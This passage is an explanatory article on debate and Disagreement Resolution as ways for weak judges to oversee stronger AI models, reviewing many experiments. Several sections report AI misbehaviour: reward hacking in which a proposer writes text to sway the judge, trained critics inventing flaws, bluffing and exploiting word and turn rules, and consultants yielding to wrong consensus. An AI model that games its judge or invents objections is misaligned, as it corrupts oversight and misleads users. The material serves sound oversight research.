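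Suppose you think that schoolchildren should wear uniforms and a friend disagrees. You look for a second statement that you also disagree about and that could change either of your minds. It might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. You would give up on uniforms if you found out this was false, and your friend would accept them if they found out it was true. Ideally the second statement is more concrete and easier to test than the first. If it isn't, you look for a third.

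A double crux gives two people some common ground, because they agree on what would settle their disagreement. But CFAR lists good faith and a willingness to be wrong among the prerequisites. In an ordinary argument, people have a reason to hide what their beliefs rest on, so that their opponents attack the wrong thing. CFAR also admitted that it hadn't worked out a reliable way to find cruxes.

Disagreement Resolution turns this into a procedure for AI systems, which the paper calls consultants:

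1. Two consultants answer a multiple-choice question independently and explain their reasoning. The procedure continues only if their answers differ.
2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every point on which they conflict, and says who has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, gives its updated reasoning and says how confident it is.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have taken five turns.
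5. The judge sees both final positions and chooses an answer. It may overrule the consultants even if they agree.

In the paper's theory, a crux is a disputed premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question that the outcome of the dispute depends on. The prompts call only for a list of conflicts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the consultants found the crux.

### How well it worked

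Jiang and colleagues used difficult questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 academic disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than a hundred subjects). They kept 620 questions on which two stronger models disagreed and one was right. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 formed one pair of consultants, and GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking the other. The judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

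In the comparison debates, each consultant had to defend its first answer for all five rounds. In a further condition, double consultancy, the judge saw arguments from both consultants, who hadn't seen each other's. The table gives accuracy averaged across the three collections and both judges.

| What the judge saw | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
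| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| For comparison: the stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and in eight of them the difference was statistically clear. But a judge who always accepted the stronger consultant's first answer would have done slightly better overall. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better with double consultancy than with Disagreement Resolution, so letting the consultants talk to each other didn't help there.

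The researchers checked whether their method worked only because one consultant was usually right. They removed questions until each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in eleven of twelve combinations, with accuracy between 60 and 77 per cent on GPQA and SuperGPQA. This is good evidence that the consultants often moved towards the truth and weren't just deferring to the stronger model. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was only 34 to 52 per cent, so there was little sign that the consultants moved towards the truth on those questions.

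One of the paper's examples shows that debate can still lead a judge to reject a nearly empty argument if the judge can check it. The task was to give an intermediate step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. Claude correctly answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6 and for five rounds called that step "crucial" without giving an equation that used all four numbers. Claude kept pointing this out, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose the right answer. It also did so with Disagreement Resolution, but under those rules GPT-4o could have conceded after the first round.

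### What is left for the judge to do

The judge hardly mattered in Disagreement Resolution. The consultants agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. Accuracy was therefore close to

P(they agree on the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the judge's chance of picking the right side. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer 60 per cent of the time and on a wrong one 30 per cent of the time. A judge who can only guess between two answers has a q of 0.5 and would be right 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent in a debate. A judge with a q of 0.8 would be right 68 per cent of the time, but in a debate it would be right 80 per cent of the time.

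The experiment showed a similar pattern. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points with the weakest judges, but did 2.8 to 3.7 points worse with stronger ones. Concession seems most useful when the judge can't follow the argument, which is also when bare contradiction is most dangerous. But such a judge also can't tell whether a concession is justified.

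Disagreement Resolution isn't a defence against a contrarian, because it assumes that both consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues say that a dishonest model would undermine both debate and Disagreement Resolution. A contrarian could list conflicts, declare itself the winner of each and keep its answer for five turns. The judge would then have to choose between two answers, much as in a debate. The contrarian might also persuade an honest but less confident consultant to switch.

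The test was also easier than real use because it kept only questions on which one consultant was right. An overseer who doesn't know the answer can't leave out the questions on which both are wrong. The researchers didn't train anyone to play by these rules. If developers rewarded agreement, the two systems could learn to agree on anything, the same problem that led Irving and colleagues to reject rewarding both debaters.

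### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when both consultants settle on a wrong answer. This was common on the hardest questions. When GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, was right only 38.6 per cent of the time. It almost always accepted the answer they agreed on, so they must have agreed on a wrong one in about six cases out of ten, even though one of them had started with the right answer.

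GPT-4o conceded readily, adopting the other answer 86 per cent of the time while the two consultants disagreed. About two in five of those switches were from a right answer to a wrong one. The consultants usually said they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so their stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. Prompting a consultant to be more or less agreeable hardly changed accuracy on GPQA, which stayed between 66.7 and 68.3 per cent.

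Studies of AI systems that discuss a question as a group, without a judge, have found the same problem. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the systems disagreed at first in 1,963 cases, and after three rounds they agreed unanimously on a wrong answer in 23.9 per cent of them. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three that began split two to one and ended unanimous chose the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The lone dissenter tended to give way, though it may have been right, and the original majority was the most common source of unanimous wrong answers.

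*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.902 between how often systems abandoned correct answers and a measure of how readily they agreed for the sake of it. The correlation alone doesn't show that agreeableness caused the mistakes, but it fits GPT-4o's behaviour. Agreement between consultants is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless the judge can check why one of them changed its mind.

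Reluctance to concede can do harm too, even among people who want the truth. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, modelled two debaters who value true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. A debater's payoff is

w × (true beliefs at the end) − (changes of mind along the way),

where w is how much the debater cares about truth. If w is 2, ending with three true beliefs after four changes of mind is worth 2. Ending with two true beliefs and no changes is worth 4.

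In this model, arguments rule out combinations of beliefs, and anyone who holds a ruled-out combination has to move to the nearest one that remains. The strategies that find the truth fastest also force the most changes of mind, so each debater would like the other to do most of the arguing. Both may then hold back and end up worse off than if both had argued harder. Caring more about truth can even lead to a stable outcome with fewer true beliefs. Bold argument is also less useful when debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, because a mistake can rule out the truth for good.

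Debate rules can also let the critic concede only before the argument starts. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic reads the proposed answer, decides whether to agree with it, and can't change sides later. Both debaters can win or both can lose. Compared with hearing only the proposer, this helped the judge in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often.

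## Do judges favour the side that objects?

If judges favour whoever objects, most of their mistakes should be wins for the objector. This is hard to measure because researchers usually assign the two debaters opposite answers, so each objects to the other. Such a debate can show at most whether judges favour whoever speaks last. If one debater proposes an answer and the other criticises it, researchers can test this more directly by comparing how often judges reject right answers with how often critics attack them. Most of the experiments used people or language models not trained to win debates, so they may understate what a practised contrarian could do.

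### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people short arguments for competing answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The arguments didn't make people more accurate, and adding a second turn didn't help either.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported a better result with longer debates. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Debaters could quote the story, and the software highlighted genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and call for more rounds, which slightly lowered the judge's score. Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, although the quotations in an average debate covered only 3.5 per cent of the story. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40 per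 cent of the time.

When GPT-4 took the experts' place, judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with consultancy. GPT-4 seldom produced useful quotations and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87 per cent) than the right one (74 per cent).

The researchers also looked at why judges of the human debates went wrong. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. The last word mattered less often. In 8 per cent, or about two debates, the judge changed their mind and ended the debate before anyone could reply to whatever had persuaded them. A rule could require judges who have just changed their mind to wait another round.

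Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had stronger language models debate before weaker ones and found that debate helped there too, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But the advantage weakened when the judge could see the passage, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still tended to beat consultancy, but by less, and it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

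### Missing information and missing expertise

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information but can understand it when a debater provides it. If the debaters disagree about whether a captain abandoned his crew on purpose, the honest one can settle the dispute by quoting the line in which the captain admits it.

A judge who lacks expertise may have all the relevant facts and still be unable to use them. For example, quoting line 40 of a proof won't help a judge who doesn't know what that line implies.

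A bare contradiction is a weak move in a debate about a story hidden from the judge, because a quotation can refute it. The 2023 researchers called the debaters' access to the story a limited kind of expertise gap, and they weren't sure their result would hold when debaters and judges differ in reasoning skill. Their judges also began with no strong opinion about the answer. The experiments show that debate can get evidence to a judge who can use it, but we can learn much less from them about a judge who shares few premises with the debaters.

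### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) removed the information gap by showing the judge both the problem and the proposed solution. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid of coloured squares. The proposer defended its own solution, and the critic could agree with it or attack it.

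The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which weighs right and wrong solutions equally. For each kind of solution, they calculated

F1 = 2 × correctly labelled / (2 × correctly labelled + errors of either kind),

and then averaged the two results. Suppose 70 per cent of solutions are right and a judge accepts everything. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41, because it scores about 0.82 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones.

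The table shows the gain from adding a critic and how often the judge erred in full debates. The error rates are calculated from the published shares of each kind of verdict.

| Debaters / judge | Gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Wrong solutions the judge accepted | Right solutions the judge rejected | Right solutions the critic attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 22% | 0% | 1% |
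| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 47% | 1% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 33% | 5% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 42% | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 43% | 11% | 16% |

Between 67 and 100 per cent of the judges' mistakes in these debates favoured the proposer, with the judge accepting a wrong solution. On this evidence, judges don't favour the side that objects.

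But judges rejected right solutions about as often as critics attacked them, as the last two columns show. We can't tell from the totals whether these were the same debates, but in the three pairings where debate helped, the judges' macro-F1 after hearing the critic was also within three points of the critic's own. The judges seem to have largely adopted the critic's opinion. They rarely rejected right solutions, mainly because the critics rarely attacked them. The critics had no reason to attack them, since they could choose their side and earned nothing by winning. A critic trained to win might attack far more often, and these results don't show that the judges would resist it.

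### What made a critic useful

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at finding them, so this alone didn't predict which pairings would benefit. With five pairings, it's hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of the models' general ability.

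The researchers give an example of a good objection. A program had to build a tree (a branching structure) of *n* points whose subtree sizes added up to a given total *s*. It rejected only totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct limit, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. The judge could do this check without knowing how to solve the problem.

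*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes the opposite outcome. A program worked for every input except 0, where it printed 4 instead of 1. The critic named that input but got the program's output wrong. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for 0 that wasn't in the program, and dismissed the objection with 99 per cent confidence.

This judge, from the gpt-oss pairing, did much less of its own checking once a critic joined in. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of transcripts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 82 per cent of correct verdicts after a consultancy, but only 31 per cent after a debate. For the smallest judge, the figure fell from 67 to 53 per cent. No person verified these labels, but the first drop is too large to put down to sampling error. A contrarian needs a judge that stops checking when someone objects, though this one usually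 sided with the proposer.

Some critics behaved like contrarians. One traced a correct program by hand, skipped a step that updated a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. But its objection was specific enough that a careful judge could refute it.

### How much of the gain came from the critic

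The judge's original instructions told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to construct its own test. In the larger Qwen pairing, this made the judge reject too many right solutions when it heard only the proposer, which inflated debate's gain over that baseline. Simpler instructions reduced the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original instructions and a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points. With both simpler instructions and the stronger judge, it was 1.9 points, which could have been chance. The judge's score after a debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout.

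The sceptical instructions sometimes made the judge itself contrarian. In one debate, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected their description because of a bug it had made up. The line of code just above the supposed bug prevented it.

A second adviser defending its own solution did not help the judges as the critic did. It made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smaller one's by 5.6 points. In the Disagreement Resolution experiments, by contrast, judges who heard two independent advisers did better than judges of a debate.

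The same team argues that ambiguous tasks give critics easy wins, because a critic can truthfully say that a sensible program will fail the hidden test. In an earlier experiment, the team had used BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 programming tasks, and it later judged 552 of them ambiguous. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine.

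However, the result it reports suggests the opposite. Judges accepted 90 per cent of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the program. In the dates example, both debaters interpreted the task sensibly and the judge agreed with them, but none of the three shared the premises of whoever wrote the test.

### When the judge already has an opinion

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* deals with judges who may start from false premises. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image molecules. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misread a later claim about how the United States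 regulated them.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for the true statement and one for the false, without knowing what the judge believed. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. People can give up a false premise after a short debate, although more than two in five verdicts were wrong. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent.

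The researchers also told AI judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate if its assigned belief was true (from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent) and less accurate if it was false (from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent). With a false belief, GPT-5.2 also fell, from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent but was still usually wrong.

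These judges heard a case for each side and mostly kept the belief they started with. That fits the worry about Hobbhahn's judge in 1800. But the AI judges may just have been following instructions, which told them to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. Without an assigned belief, results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

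### The last word and the first word

A debater who speaks second in every round can answer what the opponent has just said and gets the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this helps. Four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In five of the six model pairings, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance.

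The questions had no agreed answers, so nobody can say whether speaking second made the verdicts worse. The judge's own opinions seem to have mattered more than the speaking order. Across repeated debates on the same question with different debaters, it chose the same side 85.9 per cent of the time on average.

Carro and colleagues also told debaters that the judge held views that conflicted with their own. For example, a debater that put duty above revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. The debaters often switched to the side this judge would prefer. But only the debaters were given this description, and the actual judge had instructions to stay objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters try to please a judge, but it doesn't show how a hostile judge would rule.

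When the models argued against their own beliefs, they attacked the opponent more and won less often. A separate AI model still rated those arguments as clearer and more relevant. This is weak evidence that attacking isn't enough to win, because the models may have lost for another reason: they may have been worse at defending positions they didn't hold.

Human judges showed the opposite order effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 people read a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. They identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second. The second speaker had the last word here too, but couldn't use it to introduce new evidence. The first speaker also described the scene first, which may have given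 it the advantage that OpenAI's team noticed in debaters who set the framework.

The study used only four stories, though, and never changed the speaking order within a story. The debater who accused the culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories where that debater went first happened to be easier, the same gap would appear without any order effect. Neither study supports a general rule that the last objection wins. Some experimenters have both sides write at the same time and show each judge the arguments in a random order, so they don't need to know whether going first or second is better.

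Liu and colleagues mainly studied rhetoric. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or exploit first impressions. This moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whichever side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the mind of at least one AI judge, so an average rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. Participants who could tell which side had used the rhetoric chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other explanations.

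### When a few checked facts make verdicts worse

That last result suggests giving judges some facts they can rely on, but a small 2026 experiment found that this can backfire. A researcher used an AI model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model read the description, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for the wrong one. The judge, either the same model or one with 8 billion parameters, couldn't read the description but could ask a fact-checking model whether the text supported particular claims from the debate.

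| Facts the judge could check | Dishonest wins, larger judge | Dishonest wins, smaller judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for twenty checks, which comes from 39. The larger judge made more than four times as many mistakes with one check as with none. The increase for the smaller judge was less clear.

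The researcher read debates in which the judge had been right without checks and wrong with them, and found two causes. For the larger judge, the cause in about 60 per cent of these cases was that the fact-checker rejected an honest claim that was true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The fact-checker should have answered that the text didn't address the question, but it answered no, and the judge stopped trusting the honest debater.

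The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80 per cent of its cases. It picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, learned that the claim was true, and concluded that the rest of the argument was sound.

A better fact-checker would remove much of the first problem. The second is harder to fix because the judge has to know which facts matter, and a judge who lacks the debaters' concepts may not know. Spot checks could also favour a contrarian, as the addition debate favoured Alice, because a debater who makes fewer claims has fewer to get wrong. The dishonest debaters in this experiment argued at length, so nobody has yet measured how much an opponent would gain by saying almost nothing.

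## Does training teach debaters to win by attacking?

Training is a harder test than these experiments, which used mostly untrained debaters, because over thousands of debates a model learns to repeat whatever has won before. If attacking persuades a particular judge, the model will learn to attack even when there is nothing to criticise.

### Debaters who learned to quote

In an encouraging early experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small language model to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge couldn't read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). They assigned one copy the right answer and the other a wrong one, and rewarded each according to the judge's confidence in its side. After training, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often, even though the reward didn't depend on which answer was true.

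These debaters got better mainly by using more evidence. They quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than before training, while a model trained as a lone adviser quoted less and repeated itself more. Attacking the other side hardly affected the judge's accuracy, which was 77 per cent after debates and 75 per cent after reading two advisers who hadn't seen each other's arguments. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as two-round debates.

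Arnesen and colleagues suggest that baseless claims look weak beside an opponent's evidence. They also point out that if a tactic persuades the judge equally well for true and false answers, rewarding it can't make the judge more accurate. Quotations can make the judge more accurate because the story usually contains better ones for the right answer, but that advantage disappears when the judge can already read the full story.

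### One model in both roles

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind using competition mathematics. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to both propose and criticise solutions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they left unchanged. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

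Training worked like this:

1. As Alice, the model solves a problem and gives a final answer.
2. As Bob, the same model reads Alice's solution and criticises it.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder.

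If six verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so the debaters have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game. Both can reason privately before writing the part that the judge sees.

The instructions allowed the judge to accept standard facts from an undergraduate mathematics course without proof, but required it to reject a solution that relied on a more advanced result without proving it. This judge therefore shared far more premises with the debaters than Hobbhahn's judge in 1800 did. The instructions also warned that Bob would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

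For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice without Bob, once with the same judge and once with the true answers as the reward. In all other runs, they used the true answers only to measure results.

### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

The table shows the highest accuracy Alice reached on problems that weren't used in training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
| --- | --- |
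| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, with Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding Bob closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The difference was bigger after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which researchers call reward hacking. She increasingly wrote passages meant to sway the judge instead of solving the problem, and they appeared in nearly all her solutions by 60 per cent of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

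With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. This would be useful to a developer who doesn't have the true answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained without Bob, but stayed stable for much longer when she trained with him.

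Some of that stability may just be due to slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so after the same number of steps she had less practice at exploiting the judge. They also give a 99.87 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

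### What the critic learned

The researchers gave Bob one of two prompts. The "Honest Broker" prompt told him that his first duty was to the truth and that he should confirm a correct solution. The other instructed him to present the strongest possible evidence against Alice and, if he couldn't find an error, to tell the judge which part to check most carefully without suggesting that the solution was correct.

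Early in training Bob often conceded, but later he rarely did, whether or not his prompt told him to. Training rewarded him for each verdict against Alice but not for honesty, so he learned to attack.

Some of Bob's attacks were good. In one problem, Alice needed three positive numbers whose product was 1, and she assumed that their sum could be about 3.62. Bob objected that her equation didn't have three real solutions at that value. He was right, because the equation could have three real solutions only if they were all equal, and then each would be 1 and their sum would be 3. The judge worked through the objection and rejected Alice's answer.

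In another debate, Alice's solution was correct, but Bob claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error" in her treatment of a special case. The judge checked the case and sided with Alice. Bob also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. These complaints sometimes won him a few of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

In a third debate, with a weaker judge, Bob came close to merely contradicting Alice. He asked the judge to carefully examine her calculation of a derivative, but didn't say anything was wrong with it. Alice replied that the calculation was standard and correct, and she won. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often each kind of attack occurred.

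### Limits of 50 to 150 words

These results come from runs in which Bob had a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, his criticisms grew much longer and he soon won on almost all prompts, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

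The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, reducing Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. All three worked about equally well for Alice's accuracy. But Bob still used bold type and capital letters, and argued that the judge had to rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". He became more aggressive at 150 words and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable.

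Brown-Cohen and Kenton attribute part of Bob's advantage to going second. Untrained debaters didn't consistently benefit from going second, but a trained critic can learn to adapt its attack to each solution, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

Word limits may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error well enough for the judge to understand it. This hurts an honest critic more than a contrarian, because "Step four is wrong" takes four words, but showing why might take 300. The same limit does more harm when the judge shares few premises with the debaters, because the judge then needs a longer explanation. Word limits reduce the advantage of writing a lot, but they don't make an empty objection less effective.

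### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone. Bob now mainly bluffed, misquoting Alice or falsely saying that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. This judge was much less reliable than the standard one, though still more reliable with Bob than without him.

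When Alice could reply to Bob, the judge went back to considering mathematical details, and her accuracy rose almost to the level she had achieved with the standard judge and no rebuttal. She also started using capital letters and accusing Bob. With the standard judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit in preliminary tests. A right of reply seems most useful when the judge can't test an objection alone, provided the reply contains something the judge can follow.

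### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't care what Bob says, as long as it makes that answer better. They compare him to a highly motivated defence attorney, whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of who is right. They would still consider the protocol to be working correctly if Bob lied. A harsh critic also forces Alice to write exceptionally convincing solutions.

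An experiment with dishonest debaters gives this defence some support. The researchers told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to persuade the weakened judge of the wrong verdict. Alice gradually abandoned her instructions and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. Bob kept inventing errors, which made the judge less reliable. Alice still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as when both debaters had ordinary instructions.

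Bob and Alice are the same model, so the model keeps what it learned by writing Bob's words even if those words are discarded. A model rewarded for inventing flaws might also invent them elsewhere, for instance when a user asks it to review someone's work. Kenton and colleagues leave the effects of debate training on deception and similar behaviour to future work. Using separate models would avoid this risk but would need about twice the memory.

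### When the reward stops carrying information

The defence also fails if Bob beats right and wrong answers equally often. Alice then earns the same reward either way, so training on the verdicts can't teach her to be right. The table illustrates this with invented win rates.

| Type of debate | Right answers that win | Wrong answers that win | Difference | Effect on Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
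| No critic, gullible judge | 95% | 75% | +20 points | Slowly learns to be right |
| Critic finds real errors | 90% | 30% | +60 points | Learns to be right faster |
| Critic attacks everything, but does better against errors | 30% | 10% | +20 points | Slowly learns to be right |
| Critic does equally well against both | 5% | 5% | 0 | Learns nothing about being right |
| Critic does better against right answers | 5% | 10% | −5 points | Learns to be wrong |

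The gullible judge and the judge who usually believes the critic are equally informative. If half of Alice's answers are right, both reach the correct verdict 60 per cent of the time. A critic can therefore win most debates, even most of those against right answers, and still help Alice improve.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this for a common training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Let p be the share of wrong answers, and J the win rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones. Then p changes at the rate

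−η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. If J is zero, training has no preferred direction.

Rad and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training a small model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting its rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Google DeepMind used its own training method, so the formula may not fit its results exactly. But the Matthews coefficient gives similar information, because it is zero only when right and wrong answers win equally often.

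Training can favour a wrong answer even when right answers win more often on average. Suppose right answers win 80 per cent of the time and most wrong answers win 20 per cent, but one wrong answer in ten uses a trick that wins 95 per cent. Wrong answers then win 27.5 per cent of the time on average, so J is 52.5 points, yet training can still favour the trick because it wins more often than a right answer. This may have happened when Alice trained without a critic. Bob helps if he can make such tricks fail.

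Bob can also find his own tricks, and these may spread quickly to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of the problems, the models learned to please the judge on new problems more easily than to solve them. The researchers suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. An empty objection that sounds convincing could likewise work on almost any question.

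The danger is greatest when the judge can't test the objection. In these experiments, the judge could often solve the problem and see whether Bob was bluffing. Hobbhahn's judge in 1800 can't check claims about electricity this way. If true answers sound stranger to this judge than false ones, a critic who simply denies answers may do better against the true ones, as in the table's last row. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions.

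### Better answers, worse verdicts

Another team's 2026 experiment had a result that resembled the third row of the table. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter judge. The proposer became more accurate during training and did better than a proposer trained with the same judge but no critic. Over the same period, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

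The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer format, the proposer could answer the critic's first turn but not its second. The critic learned to say in the first turn that the solution seemed correct and then call it wrong in the second. In this format, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first fifty training steps, but the proposer kept improving. Correct solutions presumably still did better than incorrect ones, even though the judge rejected most of both.

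A judge as strong as the debaters also started rejecting correct solutions, though more gradually. With that judge, debate no longer had a clear advantage over training without a critic. The published curves come from a single run of each format, so small differences between them mean little.

The team blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong and also gave it the last word. The team suggested penalising a critic when the proposer shows that a criticism is baseless, or having both sides write their closing statements at the same time. The team hadn't yet tested whether either change would work, or whether the critic would find another trick.

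Kenton and colleagues think their results were better because their problems were harder for the model. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less to learn about mathematics. The word limits are another likely reason, since the other team's critic could write several hundred words per turn.

### Does the critic need to train at all?

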